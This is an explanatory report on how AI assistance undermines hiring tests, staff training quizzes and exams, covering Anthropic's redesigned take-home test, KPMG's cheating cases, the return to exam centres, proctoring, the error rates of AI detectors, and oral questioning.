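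Google had gone furthest. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that in-person interviews would help the company make sure "the fundamentals are there". Lerner reports that by 8 October Google had finished a pilot at its largest engineering sites, including the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Bangalore. Candidates would have two interviews by video and then three or four in person. Google planned to extend this to all software engineering jobs within two or three months.

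The order of the interviews matters because the video rounds, which are the easiest to cheat in, still come first. Someone who passes them with an AI assistant will probably fail the in-person interview and not be hired. But they may have taken the place of an honest candidate who did slightly worse on video and was not invited to the next round.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Hume's account of his take-home test is the most detailed record of a hiring test losing its value as AI improved. He leads work at Anthropic on making programs run faster on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In November 2023 the company had bought more of these chips than its engineers could handle. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter, got more promising ones than the company could interview, and spent two weeks designing a test to choose between them.

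He wrote a simulator of an imaginary chip and a slow program to run on it. The program sent many inputs down a branching tree of decisions, one step at a time. Candidates had four hours to make it faster, and their score was the number of clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's clock, that it needed. They could split the work between several processors, apply one operation to many numbers at once, or pack several instructions into each cycle. The test required no knowledge of AI, and nobody could make every possible improvement in four hours, so even the best candidates had room to stand out.

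Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but it told them they could use it for this one. Hume wanted the test to resemble the job, and he reasoned that AI could not complete such a long task alone, so a good score would still depend on the applicant.

Anthropic's hiring test for engineers held up for more than a year. Over 1,000 candidates took it, and it helped the company hire dozens of engineers. One person from the first batch scored far above everyone else, and soon after starting work he got around a fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little on their CVs. These are good signs that the test measured something useful, though Hume gives no figures for how well scores predicted performance, and Anthropic could observe the job performance only of people it hired.

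By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of the next model, Claude Opus 4, which beat almost everyone who had worked within the four-hour limit. A score above Opus 4's was still evidence of an exceptional candidate, but a good score below that no longer showed whether the candidate was a capable engineer or had let the model do everything.

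Hume first repaired the test by having Opus 4 attempt the problem and starting the new version at the point where it began to struggle. He also added features to the imaginary chip and cut the time from four hours to two, mainly because people found four hours hard to schedule. The second version lasted several months.

Hume then tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It reached Anthropic's pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most human candidates did, that the chip couldn't fetch data from memory any faster. When Hume told the model what score was possible, it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best score any human had achieved in that time, which was set by someone who relied heavily on Claude 4.

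Anthropic later released the original problem to the public, with these scores for comparison. Lower is better.

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in Anthropic's test software | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the test software | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the test software | 1,487 |
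| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in improved test software | 1,363 |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is good at programming, but anyone can download the problem and check a solution. When Hume wrote about the test in January 2026, the best solution by a human with no time limit was still well ahead of all of these. That doesn't make the test usable for hiring, because a company can't ask every applicant to work for days.

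Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI. He objected that a ban would be hard to enforce, and that engineers use AI at work, so they ought to be able to distinguish themselves while using it. Others suggested passing only candidates who did substantially better than Claude alone. Hume thought this would fail because people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, and by then Claude has already made most of the improvements. A candidate trying to direct it would always be catching up, and might do best by just watching.

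So Hume wrote a new problem, based on one of the harder optimisations he had done at Anthropic. It involved swapping the rows and columns of a grid of numbers without sending too many requests to the same part of the chip's memory at once. Opus 4.5 avoided the swap by rearranging the entire calculation, which Hume had not thought of. He changed the problem to rule that out, and the model got stuck, but it solved the new version when he gave it longer to think. Hume concluded that he had chosen a bad subject, because engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip and the model had plenty of their work to learn from.

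For his next attempt, Hume looked for something few people had written about. He took the idea from Zachtronics puzzle games, in which the player programs tiny machines with very few instructions and almost no memory. Candidates had to solve a set of similar puzzles in as few instructions as possible. He provided no tool for seeing what a program was doing, so candidates also had to decide whether building one, or having an AI build it, was worth the time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model.

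Early scores on the new test fitted what Anthropic knew of candidates' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues outscored every candidate, though Hume gives no figures. He regretted losing the old test's resemblance to the job, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The new test shows whether someone can reason through an unfamiliar problem, and Anthropic has to assume that people who can do this will also be good at the job.

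That assumption is less safe than it sounds, because the job has also changed. Hume says that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems, working out how to verify that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He knows of no objective way to test these skills quickly in someone who doesn't already know the company's systems. People who oversee AI-written code need similar skills.

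Hume's account covers the models that existed in January 2026. The first version of the test lasted over a year and the second only several months, so the fact that the puzzles worked against Opus 4.5 is poor evidence that they would work against later models. Hume himself wondered how long they would last.

### Tests for people who already have the job

Unlike job candidates, who compete for the highest score, employees doing compulsory training usually need only to pass, and they may see the test as an interruption to real work. The stakes for other people can still be high. Accounting firms, for example, train and test their auditors on the rules that keep them independent of the companies whose accounts they check.

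The best-documented example of staff using AI on employers' tests comes from KPMG Australia, part of one of the world's four largest accounting firms. The Australian Financial Review's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat* (2026) reported in February that the firm had found 28 cases since July 2025. One involved a partner who was also a registered company auditor, and the other 27 involved managers or more junior staff.

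A KPMG partner in Australia was taking a course about AI, which recommended that staff download a reference manual. They could consult the manual during the test, but KPMG's rules prohibited them from uploading it to an AI tool. The partner uploaded it to get an answer to a question. KPMG's monitoring detected this the next month, and the firm fined the partner more than A$10,000 out of future income. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test*, the partner also had to retake the test, and reported the matter to the professional body for accountants in Australia and New Zealand.

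Accounts of the case differ on its dates. The Australian Financial Review puts the training in July and the detection in August, and Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training* dates the training to July 2025. The 2025 date is consistent with KPMG counting the case in the financial year that began on 1 July 2025. Some coverage put the detection in August 2024, which would be eleven months before the test.

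An open-book test doesn't measure memory. The partner would have had to find the right passage in the manual, understand it and apply it to the question. Doing so would have shown a modest amount of understanding, but the AI tool could do all three. KPMG's rule therefore protected nearly everything that the test could still show. If staff can pass a test by uploading its reference manual to an AI tool, the test probably didn't require much judgement, and a question about an unfamiliar case would have shown more even if nobody used AI.

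### Why detected cases do not give a rate

Twenty-eight cases among about 10,000 staff is roughly 3 in every 1,000. KPMG Australia monitors over 20,000 internal tests a year, so the cases amount to about 2 in every 1,000 tests over those seven months. Both rates include only the cases KPMG caught, so they don't measure how many people used AI.

KPMG Australia could catch only what its software could detect. Software on a work computer can record someone uploading a company document to an AI tool, but photographing a question with a personal phone leaves nothing on the firm's systems. Andrew Yates, then the firm's chief executive, said that it found people breaking its AI policy as soon as it began monitoring for this in 2024, which suggests that some had been doing so unnoticed before. Trends in the number of cases are also hard to interpret, because the count can rise when monitoring improves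 and fall when staff learn to avoid it.

An earlier scandal at the same firm shows that how much cheating is found depends on how hard someone looks for it. In September 2021 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, fined KPMG Australia US$450,000. The PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings and Imposing Sanctions* (2021) describes how more than 1,100 staff gave or received answers to training tests between 2016 and early 2020. They mostly shared answers by emailing documents, but also by text message, on a shared server and aloud. The tests covered auditing, accounting and professional independence, and some counted towards the training that auditors need to keep their licences.

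During those years the firm's monitoring checked only whether staff had completed their courses and tests. Its training platform recorded the date and time of each pass, and judging by those records, the training programme appeared to be working. KPMG discovered the problem in February 2020, interviewed 1,172 people it suspected, and disciplined 1,131, about 12% of its staff. Most received cautions or written warnings. *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors* (Ho, 2021) reports that 46 people, including 16 partners, also lost pay, and that two partners left.

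The 12% covers about four years and a different kind of cheating, so it isn't an estimate of how many staff use AI now. But it is about forty times the share of staff KPMG had caught using AI by February 2026, and the firm's monitoring had caught none of the cheating behind the 12% before 2020.

The old scandal also shows that employees wanted to skip these tests before AI assistants made it easier. Sharing answers required a willing colleague who had already taken the test, and it left emails for investigators to find. It also worked only while the questions stayed the same, so the firm could have prevented much of it by changing them. An AI assistant can answer new questions, and the employee doesn't have to involve anyone else.

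Outsiders know even less than KPMG does about AI cheating by its staff. Australian audit firms don't have to tell the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, about cheating unless a professional body disciplines someone, and they leave it to individuals to report themselves to that body. The regulator said KPMG had filed no report on AI cheating by its auditors before the Australian Financial Review first wrote about it in December 2025. KPMG says it had told the regulator voluntarily in their regular discussions. In February, the firm promised to publish the number of AI cheating cases with its annual results. The 24 August results announcement from KPMG Australia (2026) mentions "conduct and whistleblower matters" and several reviews still under way, but doesn't include that number.

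British regulators have relied on similar disclosures. In July 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees UK auditors, wrote to the heads of audit firms about cheating scandals abroad. Its *Letter to audit firms regarding exam cheating* (2022) cites the American order against KPMG Australia among its examples. In their replies, a "handful" of the seven largest firms disclosed cheating, according to The Irish Times' *Exam cheating at audit firms uncovered by UK accounting regulator* (2022). The article also describes a worse case in the United States, where some KPMG auditors had altered the pass mark so that staff could pass with less than 25%.

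In spring 2024 the FRC asked the four largest firms and the professional bodies what they were doing about AI (Accountancy Age, *FRC quizzes Big Four about use of AI*, 2024). KPMG's British firm answered that it warns staff before and during compulsory audit training that they could lose their jobs for cheating with AI, according to the accountancy body AIA (2024). Such warnings may well deter people, but they don't show the regulator how many staff could pass without help. To find that out, it would have to ask for something else, such as the results of retesting a random sample of people who had passed, using new questions in a supervised room.

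### Accountancy exams return to the exam centre

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), the world's largest accountancy body, qualifies accountants through its own exams. It began offering them remotely during the pandemic, with someone watching each candidate over the internet, but has now largely stopped. According to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, candidates have had to sit its scheduled exams at a centre since March 2026, unless they live in a country that has none. ACCA stopped selling remote places for exams that candidates can book at any time in most countries on 4 November 2025, but honoured places already bought. Its diploma in sustainability is still available remotely everywhere.

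ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, gave the reason in an interview with the Financial Times. She said cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than ACCA could build safeguards, and that AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point". According to Starling Insights, a student told the same newspaper about a friend who had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot. Brand accepted that people cheat in exam centres too, but argued that remote supervision had become too hard to make reliable. She noted that very few other important exams still allow it.

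According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's article *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), two other British bodies still hold exams online. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales allows some online exams, while the Association of Taxation Technicians kept its online exams but banned AI tools and requires a webcam.

An exam centre makes more sense for a professional qualification than for routine staff training. Candidates ideally sit each ACCA exam only once, and the result stays with them for their career. An employer that runs 20,000 internal tests a year would have to take staff away from their work for each one, even though it may last only a few minutes. Some of those tests probably matter too little to supervise. For the rest, a firm could set fewer tests and supervise them properly.

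ACCA's pass rates mostly held steady in March 2026, though they might have dropped if many remote candidates had been passing with AI. PQ Magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* (2026) reports that the rate for one audit paper slipped to 43%, its lowest since December 2023, while the performance management paper reached 45%, its highest since 2010. This is only weak evidence that remote cheating was rare, because ACCA says the vast majority of candidates were already using exam centres. If 10% had been sitting the exams remotely, and their pass rate fell by 20 percentage points once they had to come in, the overall rate would fall by only 2 points, too little to distinguish from the usual variation between sittings.

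## Can proctoring and AI detection keep assistance out?

An organisation that wants to know what people can do unaided can try to stop them from using AI during the test or try to identify AI-produced answers afterwards. ACCA chose prevention when it moved its exams back to test centres, while KPMG Australia monitors its tests to catch staff who have already broken the rules. Prevention is more useful for a comprehension check because, if it works, the organisation gets a score it can interpret, whereas successful detection only shows that a score is worthless and leaves the organisation still not knowing what the person understands.

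### What each kind of supervision controls

A locked-down browser is a program that displays the test questions and blocks other websites, programs and browser add-ons on the candidate's computer during the test. It doesn't monitor the room, so it can't detect whether the candidate is reading answers off a phone.

Webcam proctoring adds a view of the candidate. Either a person watches live, or software records the session and flags unusual behaviour for someone to check. The camera covers only part of the room, so it misses a phone just outside the picture.

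An invigilator in an exam room can see desks and hands and walk up to anyone who looks suspicious, but following fifty laptop screens at once is much harder.

The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates these arrangements for teachers who set tests on paper or on Canvas, a widely used course website. "Defeats" means that the arrangement should completely prevent a tool's use, and "makes difficult" means that it should significantly reduce it. "Vulnerable" means that staff are unlikely to notice the tool's use in many cases.

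| Kind of assistance | In a room, on paper or in a locked-down browser | In a room, ordinary browser | Remote, ordinary browser | Remote, locked-down browser | Remote, webcam proctoring and browser blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI add-ons for the browser | Defeats | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Defeats | Defeats |
| AI built into the browser | Defeats | Makes difficult | Vulnerable | Defeats | Defeats |
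| AI that operates the browser for the user | Defeats | Makes difficult | Vulnerable | Defeats | Defeats |
| Hidden phone or other device | Makes difficult | Makes difficult | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Makes difficult |
| Smart glasses | Makes difficult | Makes difficult | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Makes difficult |

These ratings are the university's judgements, not test results. An exam room and a webcam are both rated "makes difficult" for hidden phones, but the university says this rating covers a wide range, so one may work better than the other.

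The second column shows that a room full of ordinary laptops is not secure. In *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, Akçapınar (2026) examined the logs of a programming exam that 52 first-year students in Türkiye took with a proctor present. He labelled 23 of them (44%) high-risk because of actions such as copying text or leaving the exam window. The proctor's presence did not stop these actions, but some were probably innocent, so 44% isn't a cheating rate.

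### Agentic browsers, built-in assistants and smart glasses

To use a chatbot in an online quiz, people once had to copy each question into the chatbot and then copy its answer back. An agentic browser has a built-in AI that can read pages, click and submit forms, so it can complete the quiz itself. Brown, who directs the academic integrity programme at Colorado State University, recorded one scoring five out of five on a sample quiz from his own class, where it could also drag items into the right order.

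Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, describes a similar trial in which the browser immediately started on the quizzes in a test course. Mills, who teaches writing, points out that students who hand everything to an agent may never find out what the assignments were. More interesting assignments, which teachers often hope will tempt students to do the work themselves, may therefore have no effect on these students.

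Course websites have trouble telling these agents from people because the agents log in with the student's own details and can identify themselves as an ordinary browser such as Chrome, according to California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). The paper, written for California's community colleges, concludes that no single technical solution works in every context. The colleges were testing network blocks, stricter logins and locked-down browsers, among other measures. The first two do little against a willing student, who can use a home connection and complete the login before the agent takes over. Locked-down browsers are more promising because they keep the agent away from the questions. Brown recommends them for all Canvas tests.

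Assistants are also becoming part of ordinary software. Missouri's examples include Gemini, Google's AI, inside the Chrome browser, so a candidate may not need to install anything. An assistant in the operating system can work outside the browser. A locked-down browser can stop it only by switching off that part of the system, and the browser's makers have to check that this still works after each update.

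Smart glasses can bring AI assistance into the exam room. Some have a camera and a small display in the lens, and Missouri warns that proctors will struggle to tell whether the display is on. Confiscating the glasses is awkward because they may be a student's expensive prescription pair. The university expected the problem to grow in late 2026 and early 2027.

In September, Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reported an expert's view that a case in New Zealand was "the tip of the iceberg" and that a ban would not solve the problem. In November, Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reported that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had told exam boards to train invigilators before the following summer's national school exams. I know of no good estimate of how many candidates use AI glasses.

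### How well does supervision work?

The best evidence for in-person supervision comes from the ALEKS placement test. After ChatGPT's release, test-takers worked faster at home but not in supervised centres. Deterrence probably explains much of the difference, since an invigilator who would notice only some hidden phones can still discourage most people from using one.

That study compared in-person supervision with no supervision, so it didn't test webcam proctoring. Dendir and Maxwell's study of webcam proctoring is weaker evidence because, as Topaz and Bahl note, less cheating may not be the only reason scores fell. It also dates from 2020, before proctors had to deal with AI assistants.

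Organisations with a lot at stake have been giving up on remote exams. The LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, used live remote proctoring during the pandemic. Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, published by the test's administrators, confirms that candidates must attend in person from August 2026, with limited exceptions for distance, disability and medical needs. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to services that helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China. The decision is evidence that organised cheats can beat remote proctoring, but not that AI can.

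Supervision also has drawbacks, the most obvious being the loss of privacy for people tested at home. GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?* cites *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, in which a federal court in Ohio ruled in 2022 that the university had carried out an unconstitutional search by making a student scan his bedroom with a webcam before a test. The article also cites Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), who found that proctoring software flagged students with darker skin for review more often than others. Software that flags unusual behaviour can also cast suspicion on someone whose disability makes them move or look away.

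In-person exams avoid the bedroom scan but exclude people who can't attend. California Virtual Campus worries about the effect on working adults, disabled students and people who depend on online courses. Mills reports that 57% of course offerings at California's community colleges were fully online in 2023. In-person exams also cost money for rooms, invigilators and travel.

Supervising a test in person, on paper or locked-down computers, removes the easiest and most complete forms of help. Other ways of cheating take some nerve and equipment, and trained proctors have a chance of noticing them. Remote supervision can secure the candidate's computer reasonably well, but not the room around it. I would trust a pass on a remotely supervised test only when candidates have little reason to work hard at cheating, which may be true of a routine staff quiz but not of a licensing exam.

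### How AI detectors work

An AI detector examines a finished text and estimates whether an AI wrote it. Some detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how surprising the words are to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Here N is the number of words and each p is the probability the model gave a word based on the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also uses "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies through the text. Pangram, a competitor, instead uses a neural network trained to distinguish human from AI writing.

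A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the source that a student copied. As *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, an AI detector has nothing comparable to show, so nobody can check its result against evidence.

Three leading commercial AI detectors also lost accuracy on passages of under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Many answers in a staff quiz are shorter than that, and multiple-choice answers contain no writing, so a detector would be nearly useless for the quiz on the payment code.

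### How often are they wrong?

Four recent studies tested commercial detectors on longer texts:

- Epoch AI, a research group, used June 2026 versions of three detectors on 500-word passages. Well-known writers had written some of them before 2022. AI models wrote the rest, either from a simple request or in imitation of a particular author.
- Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram on scientific abstracts and on rewrites of them by 23 model versions.
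- Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used GPTZero and Pangram on essays from applicants to an American master's programme. Applications from before ChatGPT gave them a check on false positives.
- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI polish published abstracts, then put the results through software that is sold for making AI text look human.

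| Test | Human writing wrongly flagged | AI writing missed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, simple request | 0–4% | 0–1% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | 0–4% | 10–18% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.02% (1 of 5,000) | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model version |
| Isley and colleagues | 0.3–0.8% of applicants | Unknown |
| Karr and colleagues, AI-polished abstracts | 0% | 20–62% |
| Karr and colleagues, after the rewriting software | Not applicable | More than 96% |

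The best commercial detectors now rarely accuse people who wrote without AI. Epoch AI found no false positives among 495 human passages, though the true rate could still be about 0.6%. Isley and colleagues got their low figures by counting only the most definite verdicts. When they also counted "mixed" verdicts and less confident ones from GPTZero, false positives per essay rose about tenfold.

Free detectors can be far worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of research by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that open-source detectors mistook up to 78% of human-written text for AI writing.

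Commercial detectors achieve their low false positive rates partly by missing a lot of AI writing, and how much they miss depends on the model that wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. A detector trained on a company's earlier models could catch over 99% of one model's rewrites but only 3.8% of its successor's, because the new model used different words more often. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged about 12% of human abstracts. The study's Pangram results are for a version that its makers retired on 30 September 2026.

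### Editing and non-native writers

For a comprehension check, the results on editing are the most troubling. A student who works out an argument alone and has an AI polish the wording may well get flagged, while one who has the AI do everything and disguises the result with rewriting software will almost certainly escape detection. Detectors respond to who chose the words, which doesn't establish who did the thinking, as the examiner needs to know. Karr and colleagues somewhat overstate the unfairness by calling the polishing guideline-compliant, since their instructions asked for a rewrite and did not limit the AI to grammar. They also studied published abstracts, not student essays.

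The best-known complaint about detectors is that they penalise people writing in a second language. It comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Who Wrote This?* (2026) summarises. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, probably because second-language writers often use a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity.

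More recently, Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But these were applicants to a competitive master's programme, so the result may not hold for people with weaker English. The direction of the bias may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

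The choice of detector matters a great deal. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing cut one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%, although the writers and ideas were the same. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The study has no native speakers for comparison, so it can't measure bias against non-native writers, but it does show that style affects these detectors' results.

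### What a flag means

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce many wrong accusations if few people cheat. Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 scripts through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 1% of honest work.

| AI-written scripts | Share of these the detector catches | AI-written scripts flagged | Honest scripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
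|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 80% | 160 | 8 | 95% |
| 20 (2%) | 80% | 16 | 9.8 | 62% |
| 200 (20%) | 4% | 8 | 8 | 50% |

In the first row, an examiner can be fairly confident in a flag. In the second, more than a third of the flagged people are honest, although the detector is as accurate as before. If everyone who uses AI disguises it with rewriting software, as in the third row, the detector catches only 4% of their scripts. Half of the accusations are then wrong, and 192 AI-written scripts pass unnoticed.

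An examiner rarely knows which row applies, because the share of AI-written scripts is what they are trying to find out. Even the 95% describes flags in general and doesn't account for anything else the examiner knows about a particular student, such as earlier supervised work.

### Universities that have switched detectors off

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis (2026) explained why in a memo to staff, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. The university had run 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in autumn 2024, so even a 1% false positive rate could mean almost 1,500 wrong flags in one term. From 2023 to 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was the detector's score, which could not establish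 whether the student was guilty.

Davis lists six other American universities that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Colorado State. The University of Waterloo in Canada switched it off in September 2025. Its announcement, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), calls detectors unreliable and biased against students whose first language isn't English, citing research that goes back to 2023. The best detectors have improved since then, which weakens the argument from error rates, but a score still can't prove misconduct.

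Some universities dropped Turnitin for other reasons. Arcadia University let its contract lapse in June 2026, mainly because new terms would have given the company a permanent right to use student papers to develop AI products.

A complaint published in Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) points out that some courses can't easily replace written assignments with in-person assessment. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for training people to use detectors responsibly rather than banning them. I think that is defensible if a flag only prompts a closer look, but a university that punishes students based on a flag alone will sometimes punish honest ones.

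### Records of how the work was done

Some institutions now record how people produce their work, because this is hard to tell from the finished text. Writing software can save a timeline of drafts, and programmers' tools already keep a history of changes. Reviewers can examine these records, whereas a detector gives them only a score.

The most informative study so far comes from a large programming course at Purdue University. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that scores each student's homework for signs of AI use. The course's server saves a copy of the code every time a student tests it. Argus searches these copies for features of the programming language that the course hasn't taught, unusual style, large blocks of code that appear all at once, and assignments finished implausibly fast. Racovan and colleagues ran it on six years of homework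 and compared the scores with results in supervised, closed-book exams.

| Spring term | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 (one exam only) |
| 2022 | 0.5 | About 0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | About 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

The correlation was about −0.52 on each of the two midterms in 2026. The same professor taught the course with similar assignments in all six years, so the change probably reflects how students did their homework. The lack of a correlation in the early years is less informative than it looks, because almost everyone scored close to zero.

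Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely heavily on AI don't learn to program independently. The correlation could also arise because weak students are more likely to turn to AI. Either way, homework with a high Argus score is poor evidence that the student can program alone.

Drawing conclusions about one person is harder. After staff reviewed the students with the highest detection scores in 2026, they flagged 267 of 584 students (45.7%). Flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three exams and the others 73.5%, but half of the flagged students scored above 65.9%, so many of them could program reasonably well unaided. Among the 150 students with the highest detection scores, the reviewers found four without enough evidence to pursue. Some had copied text from the assignment, and others seemed to have programmed before. These four cases don't establish a false positive rate,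 because nobody knows for certain which students used AI and the reviewers relied on much the same signs as the detection program.

The review took three people about eight hours each, which is not much time for a course of this size. It is mainly useful for helping staff decide where to look and what to ask. If sixty lines of code appeared in a student's file at once, an examiner can ask about those lines, and the student's answer is better evidence of understanding than the Argus score.

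## Do supervised and oral exams still measure a person's own understanding?

Supervision can keep an AI assistant out of the exam room, but candidates can still memorise its answers beforehand. A test of unaided understanding therefore also has to detect memorised answers.

The table compares the main formats, assuming that someone supervises each of them.

| Format | What it measures | Help it still allows | Main cost |
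|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Explaining and solving problems on set questions | Memorised answers to predictable questions | Rooms, invigilators, marking |
| Oral exam | Explaining and predicting under questioning | Rehearsal of likely questions | Examiner's time with each candidate |
| Live code walkthrough | Explaining one's own submission | Studying an AI's explanation of the code | Examiner's time, including reading the code |
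| Changing one's own work on the spot | Predicting and revising | Practising likely changes | Examiner's time and a secure computer |
| Practical or simulator test | Acting correctly when something goes wrong | Practising known scenarios | Equipment and trained examiners |

### Written exams in a supervised room

A written exam is the easiest of these to run fairly for a large group, because everyone can answer the same questions and the marker needn't know whose paper it is. In July 2026 about 70 people, mostly university teachers of computing, met at an online workshop to compare how they had changed their assessments. Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, report that several were setting more supervised exams, to test skills they used to test with homework that AI could now do. Their main complaint was that paper exams are slow to mark. The workshop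 collected teachers' experiences and measured nothing, and it attracted people who already thought something had to change.

The main weakness of a written exam is that the marker can't ask follow-up questions, such as what a candidate meant by a correct but suspiciously general paragraph. Examiners can make memorised answers less useful by changing the details of familiar questions, but the candidate still answers each one only once. A timed exam also leaves little time for long design work, which is often what teachers or employers care about most.

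### Explaining and changing one's own work

In a code walkthrough, candidates explain a program they have already submitted. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) describes a ten-minute version for physics students, who may use AI to write their simulations. Software first removes the program's explanatory comments, because AI-written code comes with fluent comments that a student could read aloud. The student then explains two or three passages that Engelhardt chooses, says what each graph means physically, and gives reasons for believing the results.

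Engelhardt says that a defence can distinguish real from performed understanding within minutes. In his example, a student who understands a line of code explains that it applies Newton's second law, while one who doesn't reads out the arithmetic. He bases this on one semester of informal defences in classes of three and five students, without stripping comments from the code or using a formal marking scheme. He planned to use the full version for the first time in autumn 2026.

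Teachers at the workshop told similar stories. One said that students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code, while others spent the full ten minutes on the first question, searching through their submission. Another asked a student which key had produced the emoji in their program, and the student did not answer.

Those students were easy to spot because they had barely prepared. A student who has studied an AI's explanation of the code is much harder to catch. Some participants had seen students explain AI-written work well without being able to produce it themselves. That matters a lot if the course certifies that they can program, but less for an engineer whose job is to approve code, although she also has to notice when the code is wrong.

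The workshop advised examiners to have candidates change or extend their work during the exam, or at least say how they would meet a new requirement, instead of relying on explanation alone. An explanation prepared for the old version won't be enough, because the candidate has to work out which parts of the program the change affects.

### Why follow-up questions work

Suppose the online shop has fixed its payment code so that a badly timed restart no longer charges the customer twice. The code now builds a reference number from the order number and the amount, and sends it with each payment request. The bank ignores any request whose reference number it has already received.

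An examiner asks an engineer what happens if the server restarts just after the bank has taken the money. She answers that the code sends the request again with the same reference number, the bank ignores the repeat, and the customer pays once. Her answer is correct, but an AI assistant could have given it to her the day before.

The examiner then asks what happens if the customer adds an item before the code tries again, raising the order from £40 to £55. The engineer says the bank ignores the second request because it is a repeat. This is wrong. The reference number changes with the amount, so the bank treats the request as a new payment, and the customer pays £95 for a £55 order. The engineer could have worked this out if she had understood how the code builds the reference number, which her first answer relied on.

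If she had got it right, the examiner could have asked what would happen if the code built the reference number from the order number alone. The bank would then ignore the second request, and the shop would be £15 short. It would be hard to prepare an answer without knowing how the conversation would go.

Memorising quickly becomes impractical. In an invented example, if an examiner can choose from ten changes at each of three steps, and each answer depends on the earlier changes, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible conversations. A candidate who has memorised 50 of them is ready for 5%, while someone who understands the code can work out the answers as the questions come.

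Real examiners are more predictable than this, and teachers at the workshop said questions leak once the first group has taken the exam. A determined candidate can also have an AI play the examiner and practise for hours. Engelhardt replies that a student who practises until they can handle this kind of questioning has learned the material. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) make the same argument in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*. I find it convincing when the examiner's questions are hard to predict, but neither paper tested whether the understanding lasts beyond the exam.

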